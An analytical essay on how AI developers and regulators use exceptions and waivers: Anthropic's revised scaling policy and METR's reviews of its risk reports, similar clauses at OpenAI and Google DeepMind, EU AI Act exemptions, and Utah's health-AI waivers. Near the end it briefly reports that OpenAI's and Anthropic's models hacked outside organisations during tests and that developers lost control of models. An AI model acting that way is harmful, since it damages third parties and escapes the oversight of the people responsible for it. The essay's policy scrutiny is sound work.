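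Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) justified the change by citing a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

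The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that could automate research, for instance, the company recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that nobody, including a leading state, could cause a catastrophe by stealing the model. This would probably require the security level that the research organisation RAND calls SL4. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work and assess its models' behaviour systematically. Williams and Freund note that in the old policy, Anthropic itself promised to protect against theft by states. The company kept its existing ASL-3 protections.

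Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, described in an appendix to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July. Both involve "highly capable" models, which are those that cross the policy's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic will delay if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case for safety, and this delay will last until Anthropic matches them.

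Suppose that Anthropic has two rivals close behind it, one careful and one careless. The first promise does not apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second does not apply because one rival lacks strong protections. Anthropic has therefore made no promise to delay in what is probably the most dangerous of these situations, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in cases that the appendix does not cover. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic used to start from strong future protections and might lower them because of its rivals, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and might raise them.

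The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. If a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, version 2.2 required the company to explain in writing how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than the company liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 kept only a higher threshold, for AI that could compress two years of progress into one.

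Anthropic continued to analyse the risk. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and its new reports cover some of the same material. But it no longer has to make that written case when a model can do a junior researcher's job. The new version also left out nuclear and radiological weapons and Anthropic's ongoing assessment of cyberattacks, and Williams and Freund found no explanation in it for these omissions.

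### Who approves a decision to proceed

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months on its public models and on any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those it has already covered. The company estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards for each kind of threat, and must then explain whether the benefits justify that risk, and why. It has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

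The policy's rule on safeguards works much like "comply or explain". If Anthropic describes a safeguard in one report, it must either keep to it or report noteworthy deviations, generally in the next report. The explanation may therefore come months after the deviation.

Usually the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and decide whether to go ahead. Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy. Further requirements apply if Anthropic relies on marginal risk:

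- If industry-wide risk is high and marginal risk is part of the reason for going ahead, the report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors', and explain how the comparison affected the decision. It must also give the benefits of continuing and describe what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.
- If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report.

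The second requirement is stricter than the 2024 clause, under which the board apparently only had to consult the trust. But the policy does not define what counts as a major role for marginal risk. If the chief executive and the officer consider that role minor, they can approve the decision themselves.

Anthropic must obtain a full external review only if a report covers a highly capable model and is "significantly redacted", meaning that readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with it. The trust can also request a review, and it approves the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and are asked to comment publicly within 30 days, so their comments can come after the company has acted.

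About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. The review does not cover outcomes, so it could reveal a late report but not a badly argued one. The policy does not require Anthropic to publish the result.

### The argument over the pause

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has explained Anthropic's second reason for the rewrite. As Williams and Freund summarise it, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could oblige Anthropic to adopt very costly protections or to pause. This gave the company an incentive not to declare it, which could give the public a misleading picture of the risk. Anthropic's difficulty in ruling out the junior-researcher threshold in February 2026 shows how such pressure could arise, but not that anyone gave in to it.

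Williams and Freund at first disliked the new version but later changed their minds. They think Anthropic had three options if it could not provide the required safeguards. It could pause and fall behind. It could leave the promise in its policy and use the escape clause, which would give it an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer something else in return. They prefer the last option because they would rather a company be honest about its constraints than leave a promise in its policy that it will not follow.

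The incentive they see in the escape clause remains, however, because Anthropic can still justify going ahead by arguing that its models add little risk. It must now publish its reasoning and, if the argument plays a major role, get approval from the board and the trust.

Williams and Freund's main objection is that a long report in which a company calls the risk unacceptable but carries on will not have the same effect as a pause, which would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted governments to act. They also expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, though they had doubted that it would ever really pause.

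Others object that Anthropic misled people by not correcting the many who took the pause for a binding promise, even though the footnotes contained an escape clause. Some therefore see little reason to trust the new commitments. Karnofsky describes the old promise as implied, but some critics say it was stronger than that.

Williams and Freund also argue that if Anthropic believes only collective action can keep the risk low, it should campaign harder for regulation than it has. They add that it could have made more commitments that do not depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases models above a certain capability. In their view, Anthropic could have adopted either without falling far behind anyone, so the collective action problem does not explain why it did not.

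### METR's verdict on the first Risk Report

METR reviewed the part of the February 2026 Risk Report that dealt with automated research. Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it.

Much of Anthropic's evidence came from a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In its argument, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

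METR agreed with Anthropic because of what people had learned since the model's release, including METR's own test results and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic's conclusion turned out to be sound, but its published reasons did not establish that when Anthropic relied on them.

METR's second assessment, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk* (2026), allowed for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make and still found the support inadequate. The criticism was specific to this argument. In March, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's separate report on sabotage by Opus 4.6 and found that the evidence was generally presented clearly.

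Anthropic apparently did not have to seek these reviews, because it did not consider Opus 4.6 highly capable. Without them, readers would have been unlikely to learn about the miscounted answer.

### The August report and "a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists recent changes to the policy and includes an assessment of part of the argument by Claude, Anthropic's own model. The company also disclosed a gap in its safeguards for contractor traffic. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had doubted that such reports would be useful. He explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he changed his mind because Anthropic was revealing a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming, though he made this conditional on the company not leaving out the worst.

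By August, Anthropic was also discussing how much AI had sped up its research, a possibility METR had found missing from the earlier argument. The question had become urgent because of the policy's remaining threshold for automated research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, provided that automation is a plausible cause and the doubling is likely to bring further acceleration.

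"Double" here means two years of progress in one year. In the policy's example, if more computing power and better methods bring a ninefold gain in a normal year, a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Anthropic changed the wording of this threshold in April and again on 8 July. Under the July revision, it is not enough for AI to make progress much faster than it would otherwise have been if the overall pace is steady or slowing, because AI might then only be making up for a slowdown elsewhere. The reasoning is coherent, since the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway improvement. But the change, made a week before the 15 July date of the models METR would assess, also ruled out one way of crossing the threshold.

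The public and private versions of the August report gave different impressions of how close Anthropic was to a twofold speed-up from AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentator's account of the reviews, reports that Anthropic called the speed-up significant but "not yet" a factor of two in the public version, while its central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

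METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

These findings weaken Karnofsky's case. He expected a company to be more candid about its models' capabilities once a threshold no longer threatened it with a pause. Here the threshold led mainly to reviews, reports and promises that depended on what rivals did, yet Anthropic still told the public more firmly than it told METR that the threshold had not yet been reached. The company may have been summarising an uncertain estimate, and its public statement was true of the central figure. But the public version did not disclose that Anthropic thought the true figure might be above two.

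### Reviews with the evidence removed

METR also investigated how fast Anthropic's research was progressing by October. Between 12 August and 29 October, according to Brinsa, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with staff. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times would not have surprised them. They attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI by October.

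Readers can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

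The reason Anthropic gave is plausible, but evidence that a company has found a way to speed up AI research is something its rivals would like to have, so the closer a company comes to this threshold, the better its grounds for withholding that evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted the redactions as necessary to get any assessment at all, but wanted Congress to subpoena the full version.

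A reviewer's access turned out to matter more than its formal independence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their October review of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything. Anthropic removed nothing, but the three METR researchers had seen only the company's internal report. In the November work, METR saw far more but could publish less of what it saw. Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

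Early in November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought that it already had. She works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the redacted evidence. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models.

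This could make external review compulsory for the first time. Anthropic must obtain a full review of any significantly redacted report that covers a highly capable model, which includes any model that crosses this threshold. But the company based its statement on future models, so it could argue that no current model qualifies. Its next Risk Report should show whether it takes that view.

### Whether other companies copied the clause

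Anthropic said from the start that it wanted others to copy its policy. Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, many modelled on Anthropic's. If Anthropic's exceptions also served as precedents, later frameworks should contain similar clauses and perhaps cite Anthropic's.

| Date | Company | What allows a departure | What the company must do in return |
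|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless rogue state | Consult governments and make a public case where possible |
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for US regulation |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Confirm this, find no meaningful increase in overall risk, acknowledge the change and stay more protective than the rival |
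| February 2026 | Anthropic | Industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic's models add little to it | Publish the comparison, with approval from the board and trust if it plays a major role |

OpenAI's clause followed Anthropic's broader one by six months and resembles it closely. Both depend on a less careful competitor and on the company adding only a small amount of risk, and both require a public acknowledgement. OpenAI's conditions are stricter in some respects. It can act only after a rival has released its system, whereas Anthropic could act when a rival was on track to pass a threshold. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, a minimum Anthropic had not set. But OpenAI did not promise to campaign for regulation, as Anthropic had.

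Google DeepMind took a similar position in February 2025, after the first of those clauses and before the second. It described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of its framework might depend on whether others did the same. Later that year it added the provision on marginal risk relative to competitors. When Anthropic separated its plans from its industry-wide recommendations in 2026, its policy was therefore closer to Google DeepMind's earlier wording than to Anthropic's own earlier wording. The two companies may have influenced each other.

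None of the companies appears to have cited another's clause or revision as a reason for its own. They had little need to, because their staff read the same research, they face the same competitors, and they could have reached the marginal-risk argument independently. Citing a rival's weaker promise would also mean admitting that they had weakened their own. The similar wording and short intervals make informal borrowing likely but do not prove it.

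Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their commitments without publishing anything like Risk Reports in return. So far there is no clear case of this. xAI and Google DeepMind weakened their commitments in 2025, before Anthropic dropped its pause. OpenAI cited its own security incident, not Anthropic's revision, as what prompted it to rewrite its framework.

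## The European Union: justifying another route to compliance

Companies that sell the most capable general-purpose AI models in the European Union can show that they comply with its AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice or by persuading the European Commission that their own measures are adequate. A company that takes its own route has to explain it, but only to the Commission and in private. The same is true of most exceptions within the Code.

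The Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A provider (the Act's term for a company that develops a system and puts it on the market) may decide that its system is not high-risk, as long as it enters the system in an EU database. In 2026, legislators kept this registration requirement but stopped requiring the provider to summarize its reasons for the decision.

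### Signing the Code or explaining an alternative

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act gives few details on how to do this. The Code of Practice supplies them in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

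The European Commission (2025) told companies that signing the Code would reduce their paperwork and give them more legal certainty than proving compliance by other methods. The certainty is limited, because following it does not create a legal presumption that a company has complied with the Act.

A company that does not sign the Code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. In its guidelines, which Kodama and Chen quote, the Commission says it expects the company to explain how its measures satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis comparing them with the Code's. It also warns that the company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, will know less about how the company works.

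Suppose Benchmate's developer has trained a model above the threshold and does not want to follow the Code on outside evaluation. It could tell the AI Office that its own laboratory runs equivalent tests and explain the differences. This resembles comply or explain, except that the developer must still meet the Act's requirements and the Commission can reject its explanation. The developer has no duty to publish the explanation, so rivals and researchers may never learn what the Commission accepted.

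Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the Act. Kodama and Chen still listed Meta as a non-signatory in January 2026. In his statement, Kaplan explained why Meta rejected the Code, but not how it would comply with the Act without it. If Meta has given the AI Office a gap analysis, neither appears to have published it.

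Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but called the copyright provisions an overreach. Because it did not sign the transparency and copyright chapters, it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties in those areas. A company can choose chapter by chapter whether to sign or to explain how it complies another way.

The Commission once had the power to end this choice by giving a code general validity throughout the EU. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, removed that power.

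Providers can also try to leave the systemic-risk class by arguing that their model, although above the threshold, exceptionally poses no systemic risk. This is closer to reclassification than to a waiver, the term Kodama and Chen use. The Commission decides, whereas US agencies reclassify their own systems. Demand for such decisions could grow. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the systemic-risk rules. In a statement published with the chapter, they cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold and to create a quick, reliable way to contest the presumption that a model above it poses systemic risk.

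A provider that put a general-purpose model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply and does not have to apply for this extension.

### Exceptions in the Code's safety chapter

A company that signs the safety chapter must adopt a safety framework. Before releasing a model, it must also write a Model Report explaining to the AI Office why the remaining risks are acceptable. The exceptions below come from *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text.

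| Exception | When a company may use it | What it must justify to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter duties for a "similarly safe or safer" model | The model is no riskier than a reference model that the company knows well | How both models meet the Code's criteria |
| No external evaluators | The model is similarly safe or safer, or an early search found nobody qualified | How it met one of these conditions |
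| No security commitment | A more capable model is publicly available for download | Nothing specific to the exemption |
| Substitute security measures | The substitutes achieve the same objectives as the listed measures | How they do so |
| Late Model Report | The AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith | Its reasons for releasing the model, in an interim report |

The exception for similar models has the widest effects. Suppose the developer fully assesses Benchmate and then releases a smaller version, Benchmate Mini. To use the exception for a given risk, such as chemical weapons, the developer must run light benchmarks and find that Mini scores no higher than Benchmate, give or take a negligible margin. It must also not foresee any materially different way for Mini to cause that kind of harm, or know of any difference in abilities or safeguards that would materially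 raise the risk. The developer can then release Mini without having external evaluators assess it or giving outside researchers free access to it.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls this a "pretty broad ranging clause" and gives the example of Anthropic's three sizes of Claude model. If Anthropic showed that the largest, Opus, was safe and applied similar protections to Sonnet and Haiku, it would have little left to do for the two smaller models. That seems a sensible use of evaluators' time, since a weaker model with the same safeguards should rarely be more dangerous.

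The exception makes one decision a precedent for the next, much as US medical-device clearances do. The Code limits such chains by normally requiring a reference model to have gone through the full risk assessment, so a model that skipped parts of it would apparently not qualify. If a reference model later turns out not to be safe, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

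But the Code also accepts as a reference any model that was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, provided the company knows the model well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Such a model may never have had the kind of assessment the Code requires. Companies may also disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk, and they make that judgement themselves before the AI Office sees it.

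A company that cannot find evaluators must show that it started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and that it promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It must also allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Evaluators count as qualified only if they have appropriate information security and, where they need confidential information, have agreed to protect it. The company therefore has some influence over whether its search succeeds, because an evaluator who refuses its confidentiality terms might not count.

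The security exemption rests on marginal risk, since a thief gains little by stealing a model if anyone can already download a better one. The exemption depends on what other developers release, so it will cover more models as downloadable ones improve, without anyone amending the Code. Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks have had general clauses that let the company lower its safeguards because of a rival, but the Code has none. The Code does not define "inferior" capabilities, so it is unclear whether a model qualifies if it is worse than a downloadable one at most tasks but better at designing pathogens.

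A company that replaces a listed security measure has to show that its substitute is equally effective. This option is close to the case-by-case flexibility that ACUS recommends to US agencies. A company can also take up to 15 extra business days to submit its full report, so a model can be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office has that report, though the office will at least have the company's argument that the risks are acceptable.

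### Reasons that only the regulator reads

The Code requires companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. Companies may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They do not have to publish a Model Report summary for a similarly safe or safer model, even though the summary might have revealed that they used this exception. If there is no summary, outsiders cannot tell whether the company used the exception, thought publication unnecessary or broke the Code.

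There is a good argument for sending the reasons to a regulator. The AI Office receives both frameworks and Model Reports in full, unless national security law requires redactions to the Model Reports. METR, by contrast, could publish little of the evidence it saw at Anthropic. Each new version of a framework must come with a log of how and why it changed, which answers Zhu's objection about unlisted changes. Companies must also assess their frameworks at least once a year and record any times they did not follow them, and why.

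These advantages depend on the AI Office having enough people to read the material critically. The experts who led the drafting said the office had hired highly skilled staff but not nearly enough of them. They supported expanding its safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200.

Because companies' reasons for using an exception are private, one company cannot easily cite another's as precedent, which may slow imitation. But officials who accept an argument once may accept it again, and outsiders could not see the pattern. There appears to be no public count of how often companies have used any of these exceptions, so they may be rare, routine or unused.

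### Judging one's own system not high-risk

The AI Act lists areas in which it generally treats AI systems as high-risk, including hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and migration. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight and assess whether the system conforms to the rules. Article 6(3) lets a provider take a system out of this class if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

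- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs into a standard format.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher marking unusually harshly, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It prepares for an assessment that someone else will make, for example by translating documents.

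A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if its provider thinks otherwise. The provider of a tool that scores job applicants on their likely performance therefore cannot exempt it by describing its task as preparatory.

The provider makes the decision alone and must document its assessment before the system goes on the market. National authorities can ask for the assessment, overrule the provider and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. They do not approve the decision in advance, so they can review it only if they know the system exists.

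### The dispute over the public database

The 2024 Act required providers to register the systems they had exempted. Each entry had to name the provider and the system, describe the system's purpose, and say which of the four conditions for exemption the system met. It also had to summarise the grounds for the decision and list the countries where the system was available. Entries for systems used in policing, migration and border control went into a section that the public could not see.

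The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (November 2025) would have abolished registration for self-exempted systems. The Commission argued that registration was a disproportionate burden for systems that by definition pose no significant risk, and that authorities could still ask for a provider's documentation. The argument depends on providers classifying their systems correctly, but the register exists partly to help others find providers who misclassify them.

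The EU's data protection authorities objected in a joint opinion in January 2026. They warned that without registration, providers would be less accountable and would have an incentive to claim the exemption when they should not. National governments then restored the duty to register in their negotiating position.

The final law kept registration but shortened the entry. It deleted point 7 of Annex VIII, section B, which was the summary of the provider's grounds, and point 9, which was the list of countries. Legislators wrote in the preamble that registration "remains crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but that the requirements should be simpler and more proportionate.

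The public can therefore still see that a provider has exempted a system and which condition it relied on, but no longer why it thinks the condition applies. For a hiring tool, the entry might describe its purpose as "supporting recruitment" and cite the condition on narrow procedural tasks. A summary might have added that the tool only reformats CVs and never ranks applicants, which a journalist or rejected applicant could have checked. The full assessment still exists, but only the authorities have a right to request it. They also learn less from the entry itself, because an official in Portugal, for example, can no longer tell whether the system is on sale there.

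The shorter entry will still help people count exceptions. Providers must also register most listed high-risk systems, so outsiders could calculate the share exempted in the public part of the database. If that part one day contained 300 high-risk hiring tools and 200 that their providers had exempted, the share would be 40%. Outsiders would have trouble judging how many of the 200 decisions were right.

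The reasons would also have helped the Commission, which can add conditions to Article 6(3) if there is evidence that more kinds of system are harmless, or delete conditions if people need more protection. Repeated exceptions could thus become part of the rule. The Commission can collect evidence from national authorities, but public summaries would have let others see the pattern and dispute it.

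Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes that the Commission has also drafted guidelines on classifying systems under Article 6. Providers are likely to model their own assessments on any examples in the guidelines.

### A delay for everyone

No provider has yet needed Article 6(3), because the classification rules do not apply to the listed areas until 2 December 2027. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the amending law entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the rules will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

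This extension covered every provider, and none had to apply for it or give a reason. Legislators explained in the preamble that the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise compliance. Both are fair reasons, since companies can hardly prove that they meet standards that don't exist yet. But these reasons apply to the whole market, including companies that were ready to comply.

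The delay also enlarged a permanent exemption. The high-risk rules do not cover a system that is on the market before they start to apply, unless its design later changes significantly. According to the preamble, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit by then can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

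A company with a new hiring tool for private employers can therefore avoid the rules simply by launching before December 2027 and not significantly changing the tool's design. It does not have to register the tool or document why it is harmless. Article 6(3) requires more of a provider with a harmless tool than this exemption requires of a provider with a dangerous one. The exemption will become less useful over time, because software that nobody can significantly redesign soon becomes outdated.

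Legislators also narrowed the rules for AI in products by redefining "safety component". They explained that an AI system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that only improves convenience or performance has no safety function, but it can still be high-risk if its failure would endanger someone. If its failure would not endanger anyone, it needs no exception under the new definition.

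### Permission before the assessment is finished

Under Article 46, a national authority can allow a high-risk system onto its market before the provider has completed the conformity assessment. The provider must make a justified request, and the authority must find exceptional reasons of public security or the protection of life and health, the environment, or key industry and infrastructure. The permission is temporary, and the provider must finish the assessment without undue delay.

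The Act treats a system that decides where to send ambulances first as high-risk. During a severe flood, an authority could let rescue services use a new version of such a system before its paperwork was complete. If there were a specific and imminent threat to life, the rescue services could start using it first and ask for permission during or after its use. If the authority refused, they would have to stop immediately and discard the system's results.

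The authority may grant ordinary permission only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, so Article 46 delays the proof of safety more than it lowers the standard. The authority must inform the Commission and the other member states, which have 15 days to object. If any of them objects, the Commission decides whether the permission was justified. Governments with no stake in the original request can therefore object to the authority's reasons, which is rare among AI exceptions. The article does not require the authority to publish those reasons.

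Like Article 6(3), this power has no practical effect yet, because no high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before December 2027. It may rarely be used after that, because providers assess most listed systems themselves, and a provider short of time may find it easier to finish its own paperwork than to prove an emergency to a government.

### What the Commission has examined since August 2026

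The rules for general-purpose models are further along. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, an implementing regulation followed on 10 August and set out how the Commission evaluates models and runs cases that may end in a fine.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents GPAI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected them to have signed the Code by then or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. It asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the requests went to dozens of companies, and Euractiv's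 *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that they covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

Non-signatories may therefore have had to give the explanations that the guidelines describe. The Commission has not published the replies or said whether it found anyone's alternative measures adequate.

OpenAI and Anthropic, which both signed the Code, have received the closest attention, after their models hacked outside organisations during tests in the summer. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies first handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The answers on external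 evaluation could show the office, if not the public, whether companies have been using the Code's exception for it. According to the European Commission, its scientific panel of independent experts also held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

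The companies may not need to justify anything if the incidents fall outside the Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told Euronews that this exemption covers both incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research.

The Code partly supports the Commission's side. Its signatories promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to report serious cyberattacks involving their models within five days. California, by contrast, said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet its reporting threshold. But the Code is voluntary and can hardly extend a law to activities the law excludes. The lawyers' argument is stronger for an unreleased prototype than for a model already on sale, whose provider has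 continuing duties to manage its risks.

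## Utah's AI waivers and the proposed federal waiver programme

Utah publishes the contracts in which it waives its own rules for AI companies, including what each company may do and what it must do in return. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which calls these contracts regulatory mitigation agreements, has signed at least seven since December 2024, all for health products. The SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would create a federal programme with longer waivers than Utah's and give the agencies that wrote the rules less control. Both programmes are regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under relaxed rules while a government monitors the results.

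### How Utah grants an agreement

Any company that uses AI in Utah, or wants to, can apply for a waiver. The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) requires applicants to show that they have the skill and money to run their proposed test responsibly, that they can monitor and reduce the risks, and that the test is suitably limited. They must also show that the product could bring consumers substantial benefits that may outweigh the risks of relaxing the rule.

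The head of the agency that normally enforces the rule must sign each agreement along with the office. In most cases that agency is the state's Division of Professional Licensing. Together, the office and the agency can set a state rule aside, reduce fines, or give the company time to fix a violation before it faces a penalty. The first agreement, with the maker of a mental health app called ElizaChat, gave the company time to fix violations. According to Digital Policy Alert, it had 30 days to correct any conversation that only a licensed therapist should have held.

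Every agreement must limit how the company uses the product and specify safeguards, disclosures to consumers and reports to the office. The office must audit the company regularly and can end the agreement at any time, for any reason. The first term lasts at most 12 months. Since lawmakers amended the act in 2026, the office can grant two extensions of 12 months each. Doctronic's 2025 agreement allows only one.

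The 2026 amendments also created a "joint interpretation agreement", according to the Better Utah Institute's summary of the bill. A company that is unsure whether a rule forbids its product can settle the question with the office and the relevant agency. It must meet the same eligibility tests as for a waiver and accept the same kinds of limits, safeguards and audits, so it would gain little by presenting a waiver request as a question of interpretation. OpenAI, by contrast, avoided the conditions on its escape clause by announcing its own reading of a rule.

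The office publishes signed agreements and gives the legislature an annual report on its findings and the laws it recommends, but the act does not require it to publish its reasons for granting a waiver. The office attached Doctronic's proposal to its agreement, so readers can see the company's arguments but not how officials weighed them. They also cannot object before the office decides. TechBuzz News reports that the office asks volunteer clinicians to review proposals of 20 to 50 pages within about a week, and keeps the clinicians' names and the proposals confidential until it decides.

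### Seven agreements and a widening scope

After ElizaChat, the office signed an agreement in 2025 with Dentacor, whose product helps diagnose dental conditions (JD Supra, *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*). Doctronic followed in October 2025, and then Legion Health, August AI, Nolla Health and Expect Fitness. Utah approved three pilots at once in October 2026 (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). The office does not appear to publish how many applications it refuses, so outsiders cannot tell whether there are only seven agreements because the office is strict or because few companies apply.

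Later agreements allow AI to do more. The systems from Doctronic, Legion and August may only renew prescriptions that a clinician has written. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that Nolla's system may diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it, while Expect's may assess patients and give them physiotherapy exercises.

The office has also made its conditions stricter. In the newer kind of pilot, two doctors must independently approve each of the first prescriptions, and the AI must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time before the company can move to lighter review. The earlier waivers probably still made the later ones easier to grant.

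### What Doctronic may do

Doctronic, which runs an online health assistant, wanted its AI to renew prescriptions without a doctor deciding each case. Utah would normally treat this as practising without a licence. In the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the licensing division promised not to take action against the company for these renewals. The division also relaxed some telehealth rules. All three parties had signed the agreement, although it is titled a draft.

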